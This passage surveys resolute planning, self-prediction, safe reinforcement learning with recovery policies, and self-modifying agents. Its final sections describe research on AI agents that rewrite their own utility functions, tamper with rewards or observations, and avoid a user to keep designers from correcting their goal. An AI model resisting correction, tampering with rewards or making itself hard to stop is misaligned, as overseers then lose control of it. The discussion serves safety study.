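The sophisticated planner accepts what McClennen called *separability*, the principle that the right choice at the desk is whatever it would be if Procrastinate had arrived there with no earlier plan. McClennen rejected it because, for a resolute planner, the earlier plan is itself a reason. Some people do seem to choose resolutely. The experiment in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* recorded both what people chose and how they valued their options. Most participants were either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very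 few were sophisticated. These results don't show that the resolute participants were right to choose as they did.

### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presents the best-known test of the view. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

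Forming the intention is harder than it looks. She can't intend to drink while planning to change her mind after midnight. The contract also forbids her to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking. Tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink, because whether she gets the money will already be settled. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, so people can't always form an intention just because having it would benefit them. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, adds that the puzzle is about intending itself and the nature of intentional action, although most commentators have focused only on when an intention is rational.

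David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) contains a principle that would let her collect the money. Roughly, it is rational to carry out a plan as long as, at each stage, continuing leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted the plan. Suppose the million is worth 100 and the illness −5. If she adopts the plan and drinks, she ends up with 95, compared with 0 if she had never adopted it. So it is rational for her to drink, and because she knows this at midnight, she can intend to. She would do better still with the money and no illness, but no plan she can adopt would give her that outcome.

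Gauthier's principle doesn't support every plan that was worth adopting. Suppose someone threatens to retaliate, though retaliating would harm her too. She expects the threat to work, but it fails. Retaliating would now leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat, so by Gauthier's principle she should not retaliate.

The toxin is a harder case for resolute choice than the review. When Procrastinate writes, the book gets its review, which was the point of the plan. Drinking the toxin achieves nothing. The drinker also hasn't lost sight of anything she valued at midnight, since even then she would have preferred the money without the illness. Her plan to drink is the only thing that favours drinking. Someone could agree that a person is better off being the kind who drinks and still deny that such a person has any reason to do it.

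### Why the later self should comply

Procrastinate's preferences, unlike the drinker's, have changed by the time he reaches his desk. He may well ask why he should defer to the ones he had a month ago. McClennen would answer that a professor who can stick to a plan gets 10, while one who decides afresh each time gets at most 6. But these totals count everything at full value, which Procrastinate doesn't do when he is at his desk.

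Gauthier's principle helps show when the later self also gains from a resolution. In week 3, a planner who has resolved to save her coupon for the fourth film values waiting at 6.5. Without the resolution, she would have used the coupon in week 1 and would now have nothing to look forward to. She could get 8 by breaking the resolution, but even by her week 3 values she is better off for having made it.

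By the values Procrastinate has at his desk, however, he would be better off if he had never resolved to write. Without the resolution he would have declined, which he values at 3, whereas he values writing at −5. He can accept the argument from gains only if he already thinks the review deserves its full weight of 30.

Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), defends resolutions without requiring that the later self gain by its own values. He takes a resolution to be an intention someone forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have. Temptation often changes what people judge to be best as well as what they want, so someone who reopens the question under temptation is likely to answer it badly. Holton argues that a habit of not reopening it can be rational, even if reopening it would change one's mind. On this view, Procrastinate should sit down and write without comparing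 −5 with 0. If he fell ill, he should reconsider, because he didn't make the resolution to withstand illness.

This view defends ordinary willpower better than the argument from gains does, because Procrastinate only has to leave his judgement alone, not act against it once he has revised it. But although the view supports writing the review, it gives nobody grounds to expect that he will write it, since he may lack the habit that it would be rational for him to have.

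### Predicting an act and deciding on it

A resolute planner might answer that she does not need such grounds, because her later act is hers to decide, and people don't predict what they are deciding. Some decision theorists defend a thesis like this, with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, supports it with an argument about bets. Suppose Procrastinate would rather accept the invitation than decline it, and someone offers him a bet that pays $10 if he accepts. He can make sure of winning, so he should be willing to pay anything up to $10. If the price he will pay measures how likely he thinks he is to accept, then he is certain to accept. Declining is then no longer a serious possibility for him, so he has nothing left to choose. Levi concludes that people should not assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing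 between, at least not ones they use to calculate expected values. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no use anyway, because a person choosing between two acts needs to know how good each would be, and she can't learn that from the chance that she will choose one of them.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident with a million dollars riding on it. A bet on one's own choice interferes with the choice in the same way. Hájek also notes that someone who is certain to choose rationally may still have to work out which choice is rational. And he thinks a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices would have absurd consequences. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry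 if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to choosing Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

These are strong replies to a complete ban, though Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that the thesis has a valid core and that differences in terminology explain some of the dispute. Procrastinate's case doesn't depend on how that dispute is settled. For Levi, an act is an option only if the agent is sure that he will carry it out if he chooses it. When an agent lacks that control, Levi allows him to assign probabilities to what he will do. Procrastinate, answering the editor today, can't be sure that choosing to write next month will lead him to write. So even if Levi is right, Procrastinate can still forecast whether he will write, though not whether he will accept, and the thesis doesn't permit him to treat the writing as certain.

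### Promising against the evidence

Berislav Marušić's *Evidence and agency* (2015) defends counting on oneself more directly. Suppose someone is thinking of training for a marathon and has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. The evidence suggests that she will give up. Yet it seems that she can't sincerely resolve to run, or promise a friend that she will, unless she believes she will. She seems to have to choose between believing against the evidence, resolving insincerely and never resolving to do anything difficult. Marušić argues that if running matters enough to her, she can rationally believe, despite the evidence, that she will run.

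His argument depends on a contrast with a second runner, who never gives up but has only a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner can decide not to give up, whereas winning the lottery isn't up to the second. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks it would be a mistake for the first runner to view her odds as the bookmaker does, because she would be treating something that is up to her as if it weren't. Viewing them that way might also cause her to fail.

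However, the runner should not ignore her record. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler ask how a person can consider such evidence in making a decision without turning the decision into an estimate of what she will do. Marušić answers that she should treat the record as evidence of how difficult the task is. Vavova gives the example of a long-time smoker who, knowing how often people fail to quit, finds support and avoids making the attempt at a stressful time.

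An evidentialist, who thinks people should believe only what their evidence supports, can accept all this advice and still put the runner's chance at 30 per cent. Hieronymi thinks a poor record can be both evidence of difficulty and grounds for a prediction. She argues that the trouble for someone like Procrastinate is that he is likely to change his mind, which is different from finding the work hard. Vavova suggests that the runner's confidence might reasonably be higher than 30 per cent because running is up to her. But running was up to her on all the earlier occasions too, so the 30 per cent already reflects that.

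The evidentialist can also deny that the runner needs to believe she will succeed. Suppose finishing the marathon is worth 10 to her, abandoning the training is worth −1, and not starting is worth 0. With a 30 per cent chance of success, starting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3. So she has good reason to start, and to try as hard as she can, even if she thinks she will probably fail.

Promises are more difficult, because someone else relies on them. In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Marušić says that a promise to *try* to be faithful rings hollow. But a weaker promise can be useful to the person who receives it. *Promising to Try*, a reply to Marušić, imagines a friend who promises only to try to collect you from the station at five, so you take a taxi instead. The reply concludes that if Marušić's central example really is a promise against the evidence, making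 it is irresponsible.

That seems right for Procrastinate. If he promises comments without qualification when he has a 30 per cent chance of writing them, the student will stop looking for another reader. If he says he will try but may well fail, the student can ask somebody else. Marušić's view has more appeal in a marriage, where the promise itself may help the couple stay faithful and neither of them wants a replacement.

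### Giving up on one's agency

Marušić's worry about prediction is partly moral, since a person who forecasts her own failure seems to disown it. In *I won't do it! Self-prediction, moral obligation and moral deliberation*, Louise (2009) describes a tension between deliberating and predicting one's own failure. Someone who deliberates assumes that reasons can move her to act, but if she predicts that she will fail anyway, she seems to treat herself as an object moved by forces she doesn't control. Louise nevertheless thinks that people may use such predictions in deciding what to do, under certain conditions, and eases the tension by treating agency as a matter of degree.

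Hájek doubts that there is any contradiction. People who predict a friend's choice don't deny that she is an agent, and they often make the prediction by imagining how she will reason. She can predict her own choice in the same way.

That may remove the contradiction, but it leaves the moral discomfort, which is clearest in a case that Baker adapts from Louise. Sarah is in the control room of a power plant during an emergency. She can save everyone by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She is so afraid of spiders that she would let go and run, although nothing would force her to, and everyone would die. If she instead presses an alarm and leaves at once, half of them will survive. If she is right that she would run, pressing the alarm seems responsible. Yet Baker thinks she can't justify letting half her colleagues die by saying that she would otherwise have let them all die.

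Baker explains this as a clash between two principles of ordinary morality. One is that people should avoid situations in which they will do something seriously wrong. The other is that a wrong act doesn't become right because the same person would otherwise freely do something worse. Sarah can't satisfy both by pressing the alarm, and according to ordinary morality she is free to hold the lever. Baker suspects that the mistake is in the usual picture of freedom as all or nothing.

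He prefers to think of self-control as an imperfect skill, like throwing darts. A player who usually hits the bull's-eye isn't completely free to hit it, because she can be sure only of making a good attempt. In the same way, Sarah is free to try to hold on, with some chance of success. Advice should depend on what she can be sure of doing, much as securitists hold, but blame can depend on what she has a reasonable chance of doing, partly because blame encourages people to improve their self-control. So Sarah should press the alarm, though her colleagues can still blame her for her fear.

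People can also use forecasts of their own conduct dishonestly. White, in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), holds that imperfect people have responsibilities of self-management, which require them to take account of their tendencies to procrastinate, lose their temper or change their minds. But he thinks they may not use their expected failings to obtain benefits that they would have to forgo if they were more reliable. In an example of his that Hieronymi discusses, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal a friend's secret eventually. White's principle rules out revealing it now to impress a popular crowd, but it doesn't rule out revealing it now to avoid letting it slip when that would do far more damage.

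White's rule also separates cases that actualists tend to treat alike. Gabi, who buys the tablet today because she would buy it tomorrow anyway, profits from her own selfishness. Procrastinate does not profit in this way if he declines so that the student can find a better reader. If he declines because he wants a free month, he is closer to Gabi, even though he sends the editor the same reply.

### How long a decision lasts

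Baker remarks that deciding now to resist a temptation doesn't entitle him to reason as if he had already resisted it. The decision can still change the odds. The firm resolution raised Procrastinate's chance of writing from 0.51 to 0.8, but that left a 0.2 chance of not writing.

Let r be the chance that his resolution lasts until the review is finished, and suppose that he will write nothing if it fails. The resolute planner in the decision tree is the special case in which r is 1. For anyone else, the usual threshold of 0.6 applies to r. The best evidence about r is what happened to similar resolutions in the past, however determined he feels today. Reviews that he accepted without a resolution are weaker evidence.

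Keeping a resolution may also make later ones more reliable. The psychologist George Ainslie suggested that people see today's choice as a sign of what they will do in future, so someone who holds out now can expect to hold out again. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton asks whether that information is accurate and compares the situation to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a billionaire predicts what someone will choose and, depending on his prediction, puts a million dollars in a box or leaves it empty before they choose. The choice is evidence of what is in the box but has no effect on it. Writing one review on time might similarly show that Procrastinate is reliable without making him more reliable. His editor would still learn something useful, but Procrastinate would have less reason to treat a single review as practice for the next.

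Kavka mentions in passing "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could promise herself that she will drink the toxin, expect to drink it, and collect the million. She could count on her resolution because she has never broken one, and most people don't have that evidence about themselves.

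## Risk estimates in learning agents that assume correct later actions

In *reinforcement learning*, a computer program called an agent tries acts in different situations, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns which acts lead to the most reward. It can have a long record of its own conduct, including mistakes. Whether those mistakes make its estimates more cautious depends on how it updates the estimates, and two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect.

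### Two ways to update an estimate

Both methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) for every act a in every situation s. It stands for the total reward to expect if the agent does a in s and then carries on. The agent starts with arbitrary numbers and corrects one of them after each step:

1. In situation s, it does act a.
2. It receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′.
3. It takes its estimate for some act in s′ and adds r. The sum is the target.
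4. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target.

In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the third step uses the highest estimate for any act in s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Sarsa uses the estimate for the act a′ that the agent actually does next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The arrow means "becomes", α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. Sarsa is named after the five things it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

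When the next act is the one with the highest estimate, both formulas have the same target. But a learning agent regularly chooses other acts, because if it always chose the one that looked best, it might never discover a better one. A common solution is to choose at random a small share of the time.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains that, in the long run, Q-learning learns the values of the best policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and makes smaller and smaller corrections. Sarsa learns the values of the policy that the agent follows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that a method is usually called on-policy if it evaluates the same policy that generates its data, and off-policy if it uses data from one policy to learn about another. Off-policy learning isn't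 always optimistic, since the other policy could be a careless one. Q-learning is optimistic because of the maximum in its formula.

### The cliff walk

A textbook example shows how much this can matter. An agent has to cross a grid twelve squares wide and four high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. There is no discounting.

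The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves, ten of them from squares beside the cliff. If the agent moves at random one time in ten, with all four directions equally likely, its chance of stepping down at each of those ten squares is 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025. The chance of at least one fall is then 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent, ignoring detours caused by other random moves. The Q-learning estimate for this path still settles at −13, the return for a trip with no falls.

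More falls would not correct Q-learning's estimate. Suppose Q-learning and Sarsa have both learned the values of the best path, and the agent moves right from the sixth square beside the cliff to the seventh. The goal is then five moves away, so the best next move is worth −5. Stepping down off the cliff is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the best route from the start. The Q-learning target for the move right is −1 − 5 = −6, whatever the agent does next. If the agent then happens to step down, the Sarsa target is −1 − 113 = −114, and with α = 0.1 Sarsa's estimate drops from −6 to −16.8. Averaged over all the moves the agent might make next, the Sarsa target is −8.8, and the lower values spread back to earlier squares as the agent keeps learning.

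In Q-learning, a fall lowers the estimated value of stepping off the edge but not of walking to it, because the formula assumes the agent will choose the best action once there. Repeated failures could teach a naive planner to expect his own mistakes, but the Q-learning formula does not take into account how often the agent makes them.

Because an agent on the edge path must start again after each fall, it falls about 0.29 times per trip and loses about 29 more points than estimated. A route along the top row takes 17 moves, only four more than the edge path, and the agent is much less likely to fall. Sarsa learns a longer, safer route like this and gets more reward than Q-learning during training, even though Q-learning finds the better path for an agent that never slips.

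If the designer gradually reduces the random moves to zero, both methods settle on the edge path. So the Q-learning estimate may be right about how the agent will perform after training, when the random moves stop, but it is wrong about how the agent performs during training, which matters if the falls damage a real robot.

Jensen uses a similar cliff world to show how much a square's value depends on later conduct. Squares near the cliff have low values for an agent that moves entirely at random, even when they are close to the goal, but every square has a high value for an agent that follows the best policy.

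Valuing a situation by its highest-estimated act causes another error while the estimates are still noisy, because it assumes that the agent will know which act is best. Suppose each of many acts in some situation loses 0.1 on average, with a lot of random variation. After a few tries, some will look profitable by luck, and the agent will value the situation by one of those. In a standard test of this kind, Q-learning at first entered the losing situation far more often than it took an alternative worth 0. After long training, it still entered the losing situation about 5 per cent more often than was best. One remedy is to keep two sets of estimates and use one to pick the best act and the other to value it.

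### The agent's own risk and the least possible risk

A total reward can hide a small chance of disaster, so engineers often estimate the danger separately. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, define two quantities for this:

own risk = P(disaster | a now, the agent's own policy afterwards)

least risk = the smallest value of P(disaster | a now, π afterwards) for any policy π.

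The least risk is never larger than the agent's own risk, because the agent's policy is one of the policies compared. At the first square beside the cliff, the agent's own risk on the edge path is about 0.22 and the least risk is 0. For Procrastinate with fourteen free mornings, the figures were 0.49 and 0. The difference between the two risks is the part of the danger that comes from the agent's own expected conduct and that a better policy would remove.

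Thomas and colleagues use the least risk to define which situations are still recoverable. If it is below a chosen limit p, they call the situation p-safe, and otherwise p-irrecoverable. They illustrate the idea with a car approaching a pedestrian. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, nobody has been hurt yet, but no action can prevent the collision. At 40 metres the situation is recoverable, but the car will still hit the pedestrian if the driver doesn't brake.

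Their training method gives the agent a penalty of C points for every step after a disaster, forever. They assume that disaster follows within H steps once it has become unavoidable, and prove that the best policy avoids all unsafe acts if

C > (highest reward − lowest reward)/γᴴ − highest reward.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must be above about 0.11 if H is 10, and above about 1.73 if H is 100. The penalty must be larger when the delay is longer because the agent discounts later outcomes.

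In the proof, the value of a safe act is what the agent would get if it stayed out of danger from then on. Thomas and colleagues also extend the proof to agents that are unsure how the world works. For each act, such an agent considers the worst outcome it thinks possible, but still assumes it will respond with the best act available.

The working version of the method replaces both assumptions. It values the next situation by what the agent's present policy would do there, and it averages over several models of the world because planning for the worst case seemed to discourage exploration too much. In tests on four simulated robots, it performed as well as or better than competing safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. Some violations still occurred, which a guarantee about the best policy doesn't rule out.

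### Safety critics and recovery policies

A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of the agent's own risk. *Recovery RL*, from 2020, trains one with a formula much like Sarsa's:

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γᵣ × the average of risk(s′, a′).

Here c is 1 if the situation already breaks a safety limit and 0 if it does not, and γᵣ discounts later violations. The average is over the actions the system actually takes next. A *task policy* proposes each action. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is above a set limit, a *recovery policy*, trained to reduce the risk, acts instead. The critic learns from the two policies' combined behaviour, so its estimates reflect rescues only to the extent that they have worked.

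The discount can still make the estimate too low. One of the simulated navigation tasks used γᵣ = 0.65 and a risk limit of 0.2. A collision certain to happen in four steps has an estimated risk of 0.65⁴, or about 0.18, so the recovery policy doesn't take over. One step later, the estimate rises to about 0.27 and the recovery policy takes over. A weaker discount would give earlier warning, but the researchers found that if it was too weak, the critic's estimates barely differed between safe and unsafe situations.

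The method was tested on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. In simulation, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and on the robot about three times as many.

The remaining violations had different causes. In a simulated task of pulling out a block without toppling others, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95 per cent of them. The critic's estimate had risen above the limit, but either it rose too late or the recovery policy wasn't good enough. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control for any of the violations, because the critic's estimate had stayed below the limit.

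In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) address missed alarms of this kind. Their critic estimates both the risk and how well its training data support that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or the evidence is weak. They trained a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector, with three three-hour sessions for each method. The table gives the success rate after training and the average number of unsafe events per session.

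| Method | When the recovery policy takes over | Success rate | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | never | 0.71 | 56 |
| Ordinary safety critic | high risk | 0.68 | 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | high risk | 0.66 | 32 |
| SEVI | high risk or weak evidence | 0.83 | 15 |

The last three methods used the same recovery policy, so the improvement came from better decisions about when to use it. This is fairly strong evidence that an agent should not trust a low risk estimate when it has little experience of the situation, although the test was small, with three sessions on one task. The critic recognised 82 per cent of unsafe attempts under familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee against violations. The recovery policy also learned from a limited set of human demonstrations,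 so it may be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where weak evidence triggers it.

### The last chance to recover

A situation can also stop being recoverable while the agent works out what to do. Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, imagine a rescue robot underground with 14 per cent of its battery left. Its sensors suggest either methane or smoke, which need different responses. It can use 6 per cent on a test to identify which it is, or the same amount to open ventilation doors, after which one escape plan works in both cases. Doing both would leave it with too little charge.

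Guo and Wang define a minimum level of resources below which no method can guarantee recovery with a chosen level of confidence. When each test has a definite result, they calculate this minimum by working backwards. The robot compares the resources needed for any plan that already works for every remaining possibility with those needed for each available step plus whatever the worst result of that step would then require.

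Suppose testing and ventilating each use 6 per cent of the battery. Escaping after the test would use another 5 per cent if the gas is methane and 9 per cent if it is smoke, while escaping after ventilation would use another 7 per cent either way. In the worst case, the robot needs 15 per cent if it tests first and 13 per cent if it ventilates. With 14 per cent, it can be sure of escaping only if it ventilates. If its policy is always to test first, and smoke is as likely as methane, its risk under that policy is one half, while the least possible risk is 0. With 12 per cent, it cannot guarantee escape.

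For less predictable problems, Guo and Wang built a planner that searches a limited number of steps ahead and keeps a fallback plan checked against every fault not yet ruled out. They tested it on simulated failures in networks of computer services and on a simulated robot with hidden damage, allowing a failure rate of at most 0.10 under any fault. The planner stayed within this limit. Without the fallback, the failure rate under the worst fault rose to between 0.36 and 0.63. Methods that concentrated on diagnosis had worst-case failure rates of 0.25 to 0.40 when resources could suddenly drop, because they used up the resources needed for recovery.

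### When an agent may count on recovery

The lowest risk is a fair forecast if the agent's real policy includes a switch to a backup policy that works. The backup must succeed from the situations where it will take over, and the switch must give it control while recovery is still possible. If the switch works in time in 60 per cent of cases, and the backup then succeeds in 95 per cent of those, together they prevent 57 per cent of the accidents.

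Suppose a guard in the cliff walk blocks 95 per cent of the agent's random steps off the edge. The chance of a fall drops from 0.025 to 0.00125 at each square, and from about 22 per cent to about 1.2 per cent over ten squares. Falls then lower the average return of the edge path by only about 1.3 points, less than the four points lost to the extra moves along the top row. The Q-learning estimate of −13 for the edge path is therefore nearly right, and the edge path is the better choice.

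Anyone relying on such an arrangement therefore has to test the switch and the backup together. Testing the recovery policy alone would have missed the problem on the surgical robot, where the policy never got control in time to prevent a violation. In the block task, testing only whether the critic detected danger would have made the system look much safer than it was.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) uses recovery interventions to reduce falls by simulated walking robots, and it compares recovery controllers by their "catch rate". It warns that the controller can fail and that the method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision. A human who can override the agent is also a kind of backup, so a planner needs evidence about that person's reliability too.

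Without evidence that the agent will act correctly later, the risk under its current policy is a better basis for planning than the lowest risk that any later actions could achieve. The lowest risk still helps in deciding whether to look for a better policy. If it is also high, no change in the agent's later actions will make the first step safe.

### How far the comparison with ethics goes

Q-learning values a first step much as a possibilist does, and Sarsa much as an actualist does. But a possibilist can accept that an agent on the edge path has a 22 per cent chance of falling, while someone who uses the Q-learning estimate as a forecast for that agent will be wrong.

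The likeness also depends on what causes the slips. Zimmerman leaves an agent's free choices out of the calculation but includes chances the agent can't control, such as illness. If a tremor made someone step down one time in forty, Zimmerman could tell him to keep away from the edge. Whether Q-learning also favors staying away depends on how the designer describes the problem. If the tremor changes which act the agent chooses, the estimate leaves it out. If the agent chooses "right" and the tremor moves it down anyway, the slip counts as part of the world, and the estimate includes it. The designer's line between the agent and its surroundings therefore determines which slips count, as control does in Zimmerman's theory, but the designer need not draw that line where the agent's control ends.

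Sarsa averages over the actions the agent might take, which makes it closer to Cohen and Timmerman's probabilism than to the view that there is a settled fact about what the agent will later choose. The usual objection to actualism, that it excuses people from obligations because of their vices, has little force here, because nobody thinks the agent is shirking when it takes the longer path, and a designer who dislikes the detour can remove the random moves.

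Backup policies resemble securitism less closely, because under securitism an agent's options depend on what it can now intend. A recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk crosses a limit, regardless of the agent's intentions, so it is more like an outside constraint, such as the crew tying Ulysses to the mast, than a resolution.

Sarsa's estimates may also be out of date, a limitation that actualism does not have. They come from what the agent has done so far, and each update can change the agent's policy.

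## Agents that can alter themselves

Q-learning and Sarsa revise an agent's estimates by a rule the designer has fixed. An agent that can reach its own code or hardware could also replace the rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. In both cases, the agent's action determines how it will choose later, so the value of the action depends on which policy the agent assumes it will follow afterwards.

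Everitt and colleagues model this by giving every act two parts:

act = (move in the world, next policy).

An agent that always selects its present policy never changes. In a second version of the model, the agent instead selects its next *utility function*, which scores each step between 0 and 1 by how well the agent is meeting its goal. The agent then follows whatever policy is best under the new function. The model lets the agent make any change at any time, which is more than a real system could do. It rewards or penalizes only the consequences of a change, not the change itself. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, which they assume captures what the designer wants.

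### Three ways to value a change

Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the act, and h′ the history after the act and the environment's response. The present utility function is u, γ discounts later steps, and E stands for the expected value. Two of the three value functions are then

ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′; π)]

realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′; π′)].

V is the value of continuing from h′ with the policy written after the semicolon. The ignorant and realistic formulas differ only in that policy. The ignorant one uses π, the agent's current policy, and the realistic one uses π′, the policy that the act selects. The third value function, which Everitt and colleagues call *hedonistic*, scores each future step by the utility function the agent will have by then, instead of the one it has now.

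In the paper's main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that scores every situation as 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, so a score of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total, and the agent averages 0.5 per step when it plays well. After the change, all moves would look equally good to it, so suppose it would play carelessly and average 0.1 by the original scores.

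| Value function | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | changes it |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 50 | about 10 | keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each row. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to set every future score to 1, which yields the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). Putting π′ into the hedonistic formula would not prevent this, since the new utility function gives a score of 1 to whatever the new policy does. In the worst case, the agent would then act only to survive and keep collecting these scores, which could make it hard to stop.

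The theorem about ignorant agents compares two policies that take the same actions in the world but select different successors at one point. The ignorant value function rates them equally because its calculation doesn't include the successor. An agent that is optimal by this measure may therefore leave itself unchanged or select a successor that performs terribly.

A rule that an agent may change its policy only for a strict gain gives some protection. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent following this rule will never change its policy, and Everitt and colleagues note that this holds for ignorant agents too. But the rule works only if the agent can take the same action without changing its policy. If the shortest route takes the rover over the rock, an ignorant rover counts the gain from a shorter drive but not the damage to its computer.

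Agents usually have the ignorant value function because their designers treated them as separate from their surroundings. Such an agent is like a naive planner, who wrongly expects to follow his present plan. But an agent could in principle predict the damage correctly and still use the ignorant value function. It would then be more like a possibilist, who can foresee his own failure but ignores it when deciding what he ought to do.

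The theorem about realistic agents is more reassuring. If the first policy is optimal by the realistic measure, then at every later step the policy in force picks an act as good, by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have picked. The proof goes one step at a time. If an agent that has acted optimally so far selected a successor that would do worse than the original policy after some response from the environment, it would lower the expected value, because it gives every response some chance. An optimal agent therefore selects a successor that is also optimal, and the same argument applies to that successor's choice. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as making its code run faster.

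Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance is "nearly tautological", because the realistic value function is the measure of performance written in another form. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since that changes what the agent observes but not its utility function.

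### The cost of protecting a goal

A realistic agent protects its current goal, whether or not it is the right one. Everitt and colleagues concede three problems with such an agent. If the designers specified the goal wrongly and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will prefer to become one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying acts that look inferior lowers the reward it expects.

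*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a small grid world to show a drawback of realism. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

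An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and the special squares and gathers rocks, because it foresees that a corrected successor would gather diamonds, which are worth less by its present goal. An ignorant agent plans as if it would keep gathering rocks whatever happened on the way, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

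The false assumption that lets a rover wreck its computer thus also lets a user correct an agent. According to the 2019 paper, whether an ignorant or a realistic agent is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The paper suggests that Q-learning may produce ignorant agents, which fits its assumption that the agent will later take the best actions, and that some variants of Sarsa may produce realistic ones.

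The same paper describes how an agent can accept correction without making a false forecast of its own conduct. From the start, the agent's goal is to do what the user really wants, and it treats the user's corrections as evidence of what that is. If it trusts those corrections, it will go to the user as soon as possible. The agent can predict its later conduct accurately and still welcome the change, because it expects to serve the same goal better afterwards.

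### Choosing a successor almost perfectly

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best act. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens when the agent falls slightly short in any of four ways: it chooses acts that are not quite the best, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discounts the future too steeply.

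Only imperfect choice can make the agent get worse over time. Suppose the agent's first policy falls short of the best by at most ε, measured in discounted value from the start. Then the expected loss from step t onwards, measured at step t, can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent's tolerance is ε, so δ can grow to ε/γ^(t−1) before the first policy exceeds that tolerance. The other term in the formula is the largest possible loss.

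With γ = 0.99, the best possible total is 100. Let ε be 1, which is one per cent of that. The possible loss is about 2.7 at step 101, 20 at step 301, and the whole 100 by step 460. Tětek and colleagues construct a case that comes close to these limits. Each policy selects the next one in a list. The policies earn 1 per step up to a certain point in the list, and all later ones earn 0. With these numbers, the agent can earn 1 for 459 steps and then nothing forever. Seen from the start, the loss is only about 0.99, which is within the tolerance. With steeper discounting, at γ = 0.9, and the same one per cent tolerance, the good behaviour can end after 44 steps.

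A fixed policy could also have the agent stop working after 459 steps and still pass the same test at the start. Tětek and colleagues exclude this case by comparing the self-modifying agent with one that stays within ε of the best in every situation it meets. The comparison is fair if ε describes a decision procedure that the fixed agent cannot degrade. The self-modifying agent can choose a successor with a worse procedure, and that successor need not meet the original standard.

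How much the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If later steps really matter less, the agent has lost almost nothing. If the designers care as much about step 460 as about earlier steps, and added the discount only to make planning easier, the loss is a disaster for them.

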